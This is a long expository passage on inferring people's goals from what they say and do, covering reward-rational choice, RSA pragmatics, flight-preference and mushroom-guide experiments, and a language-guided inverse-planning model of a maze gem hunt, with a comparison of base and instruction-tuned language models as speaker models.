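In the café example, the speaker only wants to be understood. People who talk to an assistant usually want it to do something, so a useful model has to connect their words to the value of what happens next. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) does this by treating all human feedback as a choice from a set of options, which may never have been written down. The person tends to pick the option that leads to the highest reward.

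Their method has two ingredients. One is the set of options. The other is a *grounding function*, which links each option to what the robot would do as a result. If c is the person's choice and r is their reward function, then:

P(c | r) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′))

R(c) is the average reward under r of the behaviour that the grounding function assigns to c. The sum is over all options c′, and β is a rationality parameter that plays the same role as α. Jeon and colleagues show that this formula describes someone who settles for a choice within some distance of the best one and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible.

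The method can draw information from behaviour that isn't meant as communication. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do, and avoid doing that next time.

For language, the options are the instructions the person might have given, and the grounding function maps each instruction to a random choice among the behaviours that fit it. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that stood still would obey this instruction, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. The robot should therefore infer that the person wants it to go somewhere without entering the water.

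Jeon and colleagues describe this treatment of language as equivalent to RSA. The two share a structure but measure utility differently, so they can give different probabilities. In the café, suppose the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and a waiter who hears "something hot" picks a drink at random. In Jeon and colleagues' model with β at 1, a coffee-seeker says "something hot" 38% of the time and a tea-seeker says it 62% of the time, so an observer who hears it gives coffee a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.25 under RSA. With β at 4, the probability of coffee is 0.12 in their model and 0.056 under RSA. The tea-seeker in their model also sometimes says "coffee", because a wrong drink is only a small loss, whereas RSA never allows a false message. An observer therefore can't simply estimate the rationality parameter in one model and use it in the other.

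The approach also applies to the decision to speak at all. If a person can talk to a robot, push it or switch it off, which one they choose reveals something about their goals. Jeon and colleagues call this a *meta-choice*. They acknowledge that the inferred reward may be worse if the observer, who never sees the full set of options, is wrong about what the options were.

### What a request reveals about preferences

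An assistant learns from a request what to do now and may also learn why the person wants it. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the most expensive. The choice alone could mean that the customer likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights. The wording suggests a preference for JetBlue, because a customer who cared most about price would more naturally have mentioned price. The customer may still prefer cheap flights when the airline is the same.

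Lin and colleagues therefore give the speaker two ways of choosing a message:

S(m | r, options) = λ × P_action(m | r, options) + (1 − λ) × P_reward(m | r)

P_action is the probability that the speaker would choose this message to make a listener pick the best flight on offer. P_reward is the probability that the speaker would use it to describe their preferences, regardless of which flights are available. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Lin and colleagues write λ as α, but it is separate from the rationality parameter.

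They tested the model on FlightPref, a booking game in which pairs of online workers played a customer and an assistant. The customer received a secret list of eight weights, each between −1 and 1, for features such as airline, price and number of stops. In the first round, the customer described the best of three flights. Each later round had three new flights, and the assistant could either guess the best one or ask for another description. Both players gained points for a correct guess and lost points for a wrong one, so the customer had a reason to give information that would be useful later. The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games.

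The messages varied widely. "i like the flight that is $64" identifies a flight but reveals little else, while "anything but american" describes a lasting preference. "one stop that is short" partly identifies a flight and partly describes a lasting preference.

After each message, the model updated its estimate of the weights. Lin and colleagues then checked how often those weights picked the customer's best flight in 1,000 new sets of three flights, where guessing would succeed a third of the time.

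| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Using only the flight the customer asked for | 52.8% |
| Using only the preferences the words described | 57.8% |
| Using both | 59.1% |
| Picking the better single source each round, with hindsight | 62.9% |
| Knowing three of the eight weights exactly | 60.2% |

The wording clearly adds information beyond the choice of flight, while adding the choice to the wording helped much less, by only 1.3 percentage points overall, though more after several rounds. Customers kept mentioning the same strong preferences, but each new flight they asked for gave some evidence about all eight features. The model also weighted both sources equally throughout, and the hindsight result shows that it would have done better if it could have distinguished between the kinds of message.

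These figures come from BERT, a small language model by current standards, and are mainly of historical interest. The test also favoured the model, because Lin and colleagues evaluated it on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which players had communicated best. The customers were given their preference weights, so the results show how people describe a known list of preferences, whereas real travellers may be less sure what they want.

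### Instructions and descriptions

Whether people give an instruction or describe what they value depends partly on how long they expect the listener to act alone. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies this with an imaginary guide who advises tourists picking mushrooms. The guide knows how much each colour and pattern adds to a mushroom's value, and can give either an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2".

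Sumers and colleagues' speaker tries to maximise the reward the listener will collect over H decisions, where H is called the *horizon*:

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the reward the listener can expect from the mushrooms in front of them. U_future is the average reward they can expect from patches that neither the speaker nor the listener has seen. If the listener will visit only this patch, H is 1 and U_present gets all the weight. With ten patches, U_future gets 90% of the weight.

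In simulations, instructions worked better when the horizon was short, because they led the tourist straight to the best mushroom. Descriptions worked better when the horizon was long, because "blue is worth −2" helps wherever there are blue mushrooms, while a literal listener can't use "take the spotted red one" in a patch without one. With a long enough horizon, the simulated guide described the feature that mattered most overall, even if no mushroom in the current patch had it.

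Descriptions also tend to narrow down the reward function more than instructions do. The simulations have six features, and if each can have one of five values, there are 15,625 possible reward functions. A true description of one feature leaves 3,125 of them, while an instruction to take the best of three mushrooms leaves more than 5,000 on average, because many sets of values would make the same mushroom best.

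An observer usually doesn't know what horizon the speaker has in mind, so Sumers and colleagues' observer infers it along with the reward, just as the listener in the kettle example infers the speaker's purpose. An instruction suggests the speaker was thinking about the current patch, so the observer draws only cautious conclusions about other patches. A description suggests the speaker was thinking further ahead.

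In the experiment, 99 people each advised 28 tourists, choosing messages from drop-down menus. Some tourists would visit only the patch shown, and others would then visit one or three unknown patches. Participants favoured instructions for the first group and descriptions for the second, and 96 of the 99 used both kinds of message.

Sumers and colleagues then measured how much reward different observers could expect from future patches after hearing one of the 2,772 messages. Always choosing the best mushroom would earn 1.75 on average. An observer who took messages literally scored 0.79, and two observers who assumed a fixed horizon scored 0.83 and 0.91. The observer who inferred the horizon scored 0.94, slightly more than the 0.93 of an observer who knew the true horizon. That small advantage suggests people didn't follow the theory exactly, even when the experimenters set the horizon.

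The theory also predicts that a speaker who cares only about the listener's reward will sometimes exaggerate, for example by describing spots as worth 2 when they are worth 1, to make sure the listener picks a spotted mushroom. Participants regularly chose the accurate description instead. An observer who allows for this can interpret descriptions more literally. Most of the improvement over literal interpretation came from instructions, whose literal meaning gives no information about the reward function.

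Lin's and Sumers's models both balance the present against the future. In Lin and colleagues' model, each message is either a way to get a flight or a description of preferences, with some probability of each. In Sumers and colleagues' model, the speaker judges every message by how well it serves both purposes. Sumers's model seems to fit "one stop that is short" better, because that message serves both.

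More recent systems leave much of the interpretation to a language model. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a language model identifies which task features an utterance refers to, estimates how much the user wants to raise or lower each feature's weight, and gives its confidence in that estimate. The system treats the estimate as evidence about the user's reward function. It doesn't need a list of alternative utterances, but it can account for what the user left out only if the language model's estimate does. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines language with demonstrations, on the grounds that language alone is too ambiguous to show exactly what someone wants.

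### What else the speaker could have said

The café observer reached a probability of 1/4 by assuming only two possible messages. If "tea" is also a possible message, a customer who wants tea has a clear message too.

| | "Something hot" | "Coffee" | "Tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a coffee-seeker says it | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| How often a tea-seeker says it | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Observer's probability of coffee | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

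"Something hot" now leaves the probability of coffee at 1/2, the same as before the customer spoke. Raising α makes no difference, because the customer avoided both "coffee" and "tea", which is equally strong evidence against each drink.

Linguists call this the *symmetry problem*. "Some of the cookies" suggests "not all" because the speaker could have said "all". The speaker could also have said "some but not all", and if that counts as an equally good alternative, the inference disappears. Degen explains that RSA can restore the inference by giving the longer phrase a higher cost. Cost works the same way in the café example. If the menu calls the tea "lemon verbena infusion" and that phrase has a cost of 0.69, a tea-seeker says "something hot" half the time, and the probability that a customer who says it wants coffee is 0.4.

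Counting the same message twice also changes the answer. If the observer adds "a coffee, please" alongside "coffee" in the first example, a coffee-seeker says "something hot" only one time in five, and the probability of coffee falls from 1/4 to 1/6, even though the two phrases mean the same thing. Similarly, a designer can raise the prior of cake by listing two flavours.

Experiments suggest that people's interpretations depend on the available alternatives. Degen reports that people find "some" less natural for small numbers of things when the speaker could have used a number word such as "two". Goodman and Frank describe a study in which most five-year-olds accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three had jumped. One proposed explanation is that the children could do the reasoning but didn't think of "all" as an alternative to "some". Consistent with this, three-year-olds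 showed signs of success at games like the one with hats and glasses, where they can see the possible answers.

For an assistant that reads ordinary language, the alternatives are every sentence the user might have typed. Lin and colleagues used a fixed set of short messages from their training data. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke observe in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) that researchers often write the list of alternatives by hand, and sometimes choose it to make the model's predictions as good as possible. When they choose it that way, a close match with human judgments is weaker evidence for the model, since part of the match may come from the choice of list.

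Tsvilodub and colleagues have a language model propose the alternatives instead. In one of their tests, the program has to describe one item so that a listener can tell it apart from several others. The language model proposes descriptions and judges which items each one fits. Ordinary code then counts how many of the other items each description rules out. If no description rules out all of them, the language model adds detail to the best ones, for up to five rounds. Across three kinds of task, the language models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable at evaluating them. This was particularly true when the evaluation required a theoretical measure rather than an everyday judgment.

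A longer list of candidate messages can help a speaker, because it gives them more chances to find a good one. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used RSA to choose messages that would lead a listener to a target value, and the best language models got closer to the target with 32 candidates than with 10. The listener was another language model, so the result may not carry over to people. It also doesn't show that observers need longer lists, since an observer needs the messages the speaker actually considered, and extra ones can distort the inference.

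*Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) distinguishes the messages a speaker could use to serve a goal from the messages a listener who doesn't know the goal might plausibly expect next. The main finding is that speakers tend to pick the least surprising message that serves their goal. In the café, that would make "coffee" more likely than "a hot drink brewed from roasted beans", although both identify the drink.

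Language models can also overlook some kinds of goals when they suggest why someone sent a message. In *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025), 35 people read short scenes ending in a question and named three goals the questioner might have. The language models' more specific suggestions were less likely than people's to involve social aims, such as getting something for a friend, and more likely to involve preferences, such as dietary restrictions.

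Other work asks the language model to do the whole comparison in words. *PragReST* (2026) instructs a model to contrast what the speaker said with plausible alternatives, and to prefer the interpretation that best explains the choice of wording. This applies RSA's reasoning without its equations, so a designer has no rationality parameter to inspect or adjust.

### Messages that depend on earlier ones

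In a conversation, what people say depends on what they and others have already said. For two messages, the observer needs:

P(g | m₁, m₂) ∝ P(m₂ | g, m₁) × P(m₁ | g) × P(g)

The new term, P(m₂ | g, m₁), is the probability that someone with goal g would send the second message after the first. It includes m₁ because the second message can depend on the first. Suppose the café customer, choosing between the original two messages with α at 1, says "something hot" twice. The first message lowers the probability of coffee to 1/4. If the customer repeated the words only because the waiter didn't hear, a coffee-seeker and a tea-seeker were equally likely to do so, and the probability should stay at 1/4. An observer who used P(m₂ | g) instead would treat the messages as independent given the goal and lower the probability to 1/10.

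Lin and colleagues' model makes this simplification, treating messages as independent once the customer's preferences are fixed. Customers often repeated their preferences, so the model may have counted some evidence more than once.

*Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (Khani, Goodman and Liang, 2018) presents a model that takes the order of messages into account. In the game it models, two players look at the same coloured shapes. One sees a letter on each shape and the other sees a digit, and together they have to find a particular combination, such as B2. On each turn, a player either sends one or two words or ends the game by clicking on a shape.

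In one game, the player who sees letters knows that B appears on a square and on a circle, and says "square". The other player sees that the square doesn't have a 2 and says "circle". Neither word expresses that the square is wrong, but the first player can infer it because the second player would have clicked on the square if it were right. The first player then clicks on the circle.

Khani and colleagues built a model that uses earlier messages, plans for how the game might continue and reasons about the other player's strategy. They collected 1,680 games and analysed the 1,259 that used common words. The model predicted players' moves better than versions that couldn't plan ahead or reason about the other player. Remembering the whole conversation helped only in longer games, and a version that forgot the distant past did better in shorter ones.

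Planning ahead also changes what an observer should infer from a vague message. The first player could safely say only "square" because there would be another turn. Similarly, a coffee-seeker who expects the waiter to ask "Coffee or tea?" loses little by starting with "something hot". If they lose nothing at all, they will say it half the time, and the observer's probability of coffee should be 1/3 instead of 1/4. An observer should therefore infer less from a detail missing from an opening message than from one still missing after a direct question.

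*PleaSQLarify* (2026) applies this idea to people who search databases in ordinary language. It draws on Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's finding that speakers often start with a brief, general description and add detail only as the listener needs it. The system therefore treats an ambiguous request as a starting point and works with the user to narrow down its meaning step by step.

Carrying beliefs from one turn to the next seems to match how people reason. In *Bayesian inference in dialogue*, Achimova, Eisemann and Butz had participants watch someone choose objects in response to ambiguous descriptions. Over four rounds, participants inferred that person's preferences. A model that used each round's posterior as the next round's prior predicted their answers better than one that started afresh each round.

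Researchers have been slow to extend RSA beyond single messages. Anderson, in *Tell Me Everything You Know*, proposes a way to track what each participant believes and what they all take for granted as a conversation goes on. Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Rational Speech Act*, extend RSA to conversations in which two people work towards a shared goal, and report more consistent and collaborative behaviour than existing methods produced.

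*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simpler game for language models, in which a speaker reveals one feature of a hidden object per turn and a listener narrows down the candidates. Besides crossing out objects that lack the feature, the listener can consider why the speaker chose it, because a good speaker would start with the feature that rules out the most candidates. But the hidden object never changes and every revealed feature remains true, so the listener never has to discard an earlier message.

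## Scoring real sentences and combining them with actions

The café customer chose between two or three messages, but the person in the maze could have said "Can you unlock the blue door for me?", "Blue door, please" or countless other things. An observer using Bayes' rule needs the probability of the actual sentence under every goal. Nobody can write down probabilities for all possible sentences in advance, because even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³² strings of eight words, the length of the first request.

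A language model can fill this gap because it gives a probability to any string of words. At each point in a sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every *token*, which may be only part of a word). Multiplying these gives the probability of a sentence u made up of words w₁, w₂ and so on:

P(u | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × P(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂) × …

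Ying and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to supply the likelihoods for the gem hunt in this way. A planning program works out which door leads to which gem, and GPT-3 only estimates how someone would word a request for the help the plan requires.

### From a goal to a sentence

The model describes step by step how a goal leads to what an observer sees and hears. It first picks one of the four gems at random, each with probability 1/4.

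It then computes a joint plan for the person and the robot, who take turns to act. The plan is a *Boltzmann policy*, a rule that makes cheaper actions more probable but never completely excludes expensive ones:

π(a | s, g) = exp(Q(s, a, g) / T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′, g) / T)

Here s is the current state of the maze, a is an action and g is the gem. Q is the negative of the lowest cost of any plan that starts with a and ends with the person picking up g, so lower-cost plans score higher. The sum runs over every action a′ available in s. T is the *temperature*, which sets how noisy the choices are, and 1/T plays the same role as the rationality parameter.

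Suppose a plan to reach the gem costs 10 if it starts with a step towards the gem and 12 if it starts with a step away, because the person has to come back. If these are the only options, the person steps towards the gem 88% of the time when the temperature T is 1, 62% when T is 4 and 53% when T is 16. For a gem in the opposite direction the costs are reversed, so when T is 1, a step is about 7 times as likely if the person wants the gem it leads towards as it is if they want the other one.

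The next stage picks out the actions worth mentioning. The program follows the plan with T at zero, so it always takes the best action. It discards ordinary movement and keeps only what the robot would need to do, such as hand over a key or unlock a door. This leaves unlocking the blue door for the blue and yellow gems, unlocking the red door for the red gem, and nothing for the green gem.

The model also includes the choice of whether to speak. If the plan contains something worth mentioning, the person speaks with a probability of 0.95, and otherwise with a probability of 0.05. Someone who wants the green gem is therefore unlikely to ask for any door. Silence has a probability of 0.95 under green and 0.05 under each of the other gems, so an onlooker who knows that the person said nothing should raise the probability of green from 25% to about 86%.

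If the person speaks, the language model scores the sentence. Its prompt contains the selected actions, written in a formal planning notation, and seven examples that pair such actions with ordinary English. One example pairs the robot unlocking a red door with "Can you unlock the red door for me?" The prompt doesn't include the maze or the name of the gem. The blue and yellow gems therefore tie after the request for the blue door, because the robot does the same thing in both plans. A language model that received only the name of the gem might have favoured the blue one because the word "blue" appears in the request.

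### Updating on words and steps

The observer multiplies the prior by the probability of the sentence, then by the probability of each action as it happens:

P(g | u, actions) ∝ P(g) × P(u | plan for g) × Π P(action | plan for g)

The symbol Π means the observer multiplies the probabilities of all the actions the person and the robot have taken so far. A program keeps a weight for each gem, updates the weights after every action, and rescales them to add up to one.

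The table below works through a request and one step, using invented likelihoods. The step takes the person nearer to the blue gem.

| Gem | Prior | Likelihood of request | After the request | Likelihood of step | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.465 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.465 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Green | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

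The probabilities after the request serve as the prior for the step.

The request nearly rules out red and green but doesn't distinguish blue from yellow. The step favors blue over yellow, but it would be weak evidence on its own. An observer who missed the request would give blue a probability of only 0.44 after this step, and 0.64 after a second one like it.

Real sentence probabilities are far smaller than 0.8, because each extra word multiplies the probability by another fraction. Their small size doesn't affect the result, because only the ratios between a sentence's probabilities under different goals matter.

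### One mind for two players

A full account of the gem hunt would be much more complicated. The robot doesn't know the goal at the start, so an onlooker would have to model what the robot believes about the goal and how the person's words change that belief. The person chooses those words with the robot's interpretation in mind, and the robot may allow for this when interpreting them. Each layer of reasoning contains a model of the layer below it, so the calculation soon becomes impractical.

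Ying and colleagues avoid these layers by treating the person and the robot as a single agent with one goal and one plan. They acknowledge that this is odd, because a single mind wouldn't need to tell itself the plan. They defend it partly as an approximation that spares the observer much work, and partly by appealing to a theory of cooperation called the *Imagined We*.

According to this theory, each partner imagines one mind directing both of them and asks what "we" must want, given what the two of them have done and said. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues) extends the theory to messages. The shared mind doesn't exist, and two partners may imagine slightly different versions of it. Communication brings those versions closer.

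Stacy and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with an experiment in which an adult asked a toddler for help getting one of two identical objects. Both were the same distance from the child, but one was close to the adult. Children fetched the object far from the adult more often when the adult's hands were free than when they were full. An adult with free hands could easily have picked up the nearer object, so the adult probably wanted the other one. The child can infer this by considering how two people would sensibly share the work, without considering what the adult thinks the child will think.

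Stacy and colleagues also ran simulations with pairs of programs. One program was told which item on a grid was the target, and could move to it, send a signal naming one feature such as "red", or give up. If it sent a signal, the other program then had a turn. Reaching the target earned 8 points, and each step took away 1. With nine items on the grid, every possible signal fitted at least two of them.

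When there were nine items and asking for help was the best option, pairs of programs using the Imagined We earned 71.5% of the best possible score, while pairs using a version of RSA earned 3.7%. The RSA receiver considered what a signal might refer to but ignored which partner was better placed to fetch each item, so the signals were too ambiguous to be worth sending. The simulations show that dividing up the work can resolve a lot of ambiguity. They are not evidence that people rely on it, because no people took part and both programs in a pair reasoned in the same way.

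An observer that treats two players as one mind can't represent a misunderstanding between them. If the robot mishears the request and goes to fetch the red key, the observer treats this as part of the team's plan and counts it as evidence that the red gem is the goal.

### How closely the model matched people

Ying and colleagues tested the model on 20 scenarios set in six mazes. Each scenario began with an instruction, followed by a series of moves. Half of the 120 participants saw the scenarios with the instructions, and the other half saw only the moves. Each person judged ten scenarios, which paused at four or five points so they could select every gem that seemed likely. Participants earned a bonus based on the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities.

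The researchers split probability equally among the options each person selected, so someone who chose blue and yellow counted as giving each 50%. They then averaged the answers of the roughly 30 people who judged each scenario in each condition. The results describe a group better than an individual, because nobody could report that blue was somewhat more likely than yellow.

The model's probabilities correlated with these averages at 0.965 when both the model and the people had the instruction, and at 0.925 when neither did. A model that ignored the instructions still correlated at 0.87 with the people who had seen them. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the moves, which leave little doubt about the gem by the end of a scenario. The first judgment is a better test of the sentence scoring because nobody has moved yet.

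| Average probability given to the true gem | First judgment | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, without instruction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, without instruction | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

At the first judgment, the instruction more than doubled the probability that both people and the model assigned to the true gem. The model didn't get closer to certainty because some instructions, like the request for the blue door, fit two gems equally well. Without an instruction, the model initially gave the true gem a probability of exactly 0.25, because this version doesn't treat the absence of an instruction as evidence.

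Observers who had the instruction learned almost nothing from the moves in the first half of a scenario, because those moves mostly carried out what the instruction had already revealed, as when the robot fetched the blue key. Observers without the instruction learned a lot from the same moves. In the blue-door scenario, people in the two groups gave similar answers only once the robot had unlocked the door.

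The researchers fitted only the temperature to people's answers and chose a value of 1. The correlation was high across a wide range of values, but fell once the temperature rose above 1 with instructions or above 2 without them. People seem to expect some noise in how others act, but not much.

### Where the speaker model is too simple

Ying and colleagues wrote all 20 instructions and the seven examples in the prompt themselves. Most of the instructions are short, clear requests for a key or a door, so the experiment is a weak test of how the method would handle the vague or rambling messages people send to assistants.

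Ying and colleagues also chose by hand which kinds of action were worth mentioning. This is easy in a maze, where the robot can do little besides carry keys and open doors. For a shopping assistant, a designer would have to decide whether customers are more likely to mention a brand, a price or a quantity. They suggest that in a better model, the speaker would mention whatever distinguishes the plan from others the listener might expect, as the speaker in RSA does.

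Another simplification is that the speaker always has the best plan in mind and describes everything the robot must do. Real speakers leave things out and sometimes miss the best route. If someone who wants the red gem overlooks the red door and asks the robot to open the blue one, the model compares that request with a plan to open the red door and gives it a very low probability. CLIPS, a successor presented in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), allows for incomplete requests. It lets the speaker mention any small selection of the planned actions, and adds up the probability of the sentence over all the possible selections.

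The model can also misread someone who stands still, as Ying and colleagues noticed informally while using it. This happens because the model treats every idle turn as a separate choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone heading for the green gem pauses on one turn in four, while someone waiting for the robot to open a door pauses on three in four. Five idle turns in a row then favour the second explanation by 243 to 1, although the person may only have been distracted once.

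Some systems have a language model translate sentences instead of scoring them. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to turn descriptions of a game show, such as a contestant picking up a green key, into code for an inverse planner. This works well when a narrator describes what someone did, because the narrator's wording is not evidence about that person's goal. It is riskier when the speaker's own goal is being inferred. A translator given "Can you get that door?" has to choose one door, whereas a scoring model can keep several doors as possibilities and use later actions to choose between them.

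### Which language model to use

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text by many different writers. Developers train most models further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which produces an *instruction-tuned* or *chat-tuned* model. Most people who use a chatbot are using this kind.

Ying and colleagues chose Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, because its probabilities for sentences seemed reasonably well calibrated and they did not need a model that wrote well. In CLIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used either Curie or another base model, davinci-002, explaining that base models give "more diffuse probabilities".

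To see why this is useful, suppose a language model's overconfidence squares every likelihood in the gem table. After the same request, the observer gives red a probability of 0.008 instead of 0.058. This is the same kind of mistake as setting the rationality parameter too high. If the gem is red, the observer will need much more evidence to correct the mistake.

Later studies support the concern about tuned models, though mostly through other tasks. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A every time. They also tested OLMo-2, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the requested probabilities) to 1 (a complete mismatch), its score rose from 0.24 for the base model to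 0.44 after the final stage. Base models did better, but all of them failed on some of the harder distributions.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models on multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 points, so the tuned versions are a worse choice for an observer who wants only the probabilities.

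The closest evidence from real conversations comes from *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven base models with their tuned versions. The tuned versions gave high probabilities to their own sentences and much lower ones to sentences people had written, while the base versions gave both about the same probability.

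Kang and colleagues also had models play a traveller with a private list of preferences. In one conversation, the assistant opened by asking how the traveller was. The human and the base model said only that they were well, while the tuned model went straight on to ask for somewhere with outdoor seating. On average, people expressed 0.9 preferences per message, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and tuned models 2.8 to 6.6. Part of this gap may come from the automatic counting, since tuned models tended to copy the wording of the list, which makes preferences easier to detect. Even so, an observer who used a tuned model as the speaker model would expect people to state their goals at once, and would infer too much from what an opening message left out.

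*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) complicates the case for base models. It measures how well different models predict what real users typed to chatbots, with and without a short description of what the user wanted. The measure is *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. The results below are for models with 8 billion parameters on PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations.

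| Model | Without the user's goal | With the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 90.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| UserLM, trained on users' messages | 14.9 | 7.4 |

Naous and colleagues found that the tuned version of Llama 3 predicted users' messages better than the base version. They looked only at each model's score on human text, whereas Kang and colleagues compared that score with the model's score on its own text, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Naous and colleagues had also tried several prompts for the tuned models and kept the one that worked best.

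Goal inference depends less on either score than on how much the probability of a message changes with the goal. The base model looks better on this measure. A description of the goal more than halved its perplexity but reduced the tuned model's by only a tenth. This result is tentative, because the description may have helped the base model simply by showing what kind of text to continue, and because the tuned model benefited more in the smaller pair of models, with 1 billion parameters.

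UserLM did far better than either. Naous and colleagues made it by training a base model to predict the user's messages in about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Starting from a tuned model gave worse results. Knowing the goal made each token of a user's message about twice as probable on average, which would make a ten-token message about 1,000 times as probable. This gain is probably overestimated, because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of users' goals after reading the whole conversation, so they may contain details that the user revealed only later. Still, the result suggests that a good speaker model needs training on the kind of speaker it has to predict.

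Tuned models can still work when the observer needs only to pick the likeliest goal. Ma and colleagues tested their role-play method, which used a tuned version of Llama 3, on multiple-choice questions with five answers. They wrote four paraphrases of each answer to make 20 possible goals, then used the original wording of the correct answer as the message. The 8-billion-parameter model picked a matching paraphrase 94.4% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter model did no better, at 88.3%. The test mainly measures how well a model recognises paraphrases, and because only the top choice counts, it doesn't show whether the probabilities are accurate.

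None of these studies replaced a base model with its tuned version inside a program like Ying's and compared the resulting beliefs about goals. The evidence for using base models is therefore indirect, although researchers do choose them for this kind of work. *(RSA)^2*, for example, uses base versions of Mistral and Llama to propose 50 alternative utterances for each scene and to estimate how common each one is.

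### Asking for a likelihood

Scoring a sentence requires access to the probabilities of words that the language model didn't generate, so Ma and colleagues could use only open models. With a closed model, researchers can instead ask the model to state the likelihood in words. This may also avoid some of the problems with tuning, since GPT-4o gave the right percentages when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the distribution it had failed to follow.

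Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, tried this with exaggerated prices, such as a kettle that supposedly cost $10,000. When they asked three chat models directly what the true price was likely to be, the answers correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53. They then asked the same models how likely each price was, and how likely a speaker with a certain goal would be to name a certain figure, and put the answers into an RSA model. The correlation rose to between 0.76 and 0.80. It exceeded 0.9 when they kept the models' priors but calculated the speaker's behaviour with the RSA formula. The chat models evidently estimated prices better than they estimated what speakers would say. Tsvilodub and colleagues also fitted two settings to the human data, which will have helped the RSA models somewhat.

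Other systems use coarser scores. *AutoToM* (2025) has a language model label an utterance as likely or unlikely, given the speaker's goal. Its prompt includes a rule that someone who wants to help will say what they believe, and someone who wants to hinder will say something different. This rule is part of the speaker model, and a designer can read and change it but can't easily check it against data. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal. It then compares these predictions with what the person did, and the robot uses the degree of match as an approximate likelihood.

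All of these methods use the language model for one ingredient of Bayes' rule and leave some or all of the calculation to other code. A designer could instead give the language model the whole conversation and ask for the posterior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models were inaccurate at such updates when they answered without reasoning first. They were much more accurate when they reasoned first. They then set up the likelihoods and Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were in arithmetic, which a few lines of code would avoid.

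## Checking the assumption that the speaker is rational

In speaker models, a speaker is "rational" in the narrow sense that the better a message or action serves the speaker's goal, the more probable it is. If one message's utility is 1 higher than another's, the speaker is e^α times as likely to choose it, where α is the rationality parameter. That is about 2.7 times when α is 1 and 55 times when α is 4. This definition doesn't require the goal to be sensible, but it does imply that mistakes should be random, and that the more utility a mistake loses, the rarer it should be.

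Some models make weaker assumptions about how rationally people speak than about how rationally they act. Ying and colleagues assume that the person in the maze plans well, but they do not assume that the person chooses words to teach the observer.

### How speakers fall short

Real mistakes often follow a pattern. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs, all of which can affect a message. A café customer may forget to ask for decaf. The person in the maze may tell the robot to use its only key on the wrong door. A customer who wrongly thinks the café has run out of tea will ask for coffee.

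People also say more or less than they need to. Listeners who hear "the tall cup" usually expect a short cup nearby, because otherwise "tall" would be unnecessary. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews evidence that listeners stop making this inference when they know the speaker habitually adds needless words or misnames things.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work. An observer who treats all mistakes as random noise can't distinguish this from the opposite explanation, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

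### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the goal

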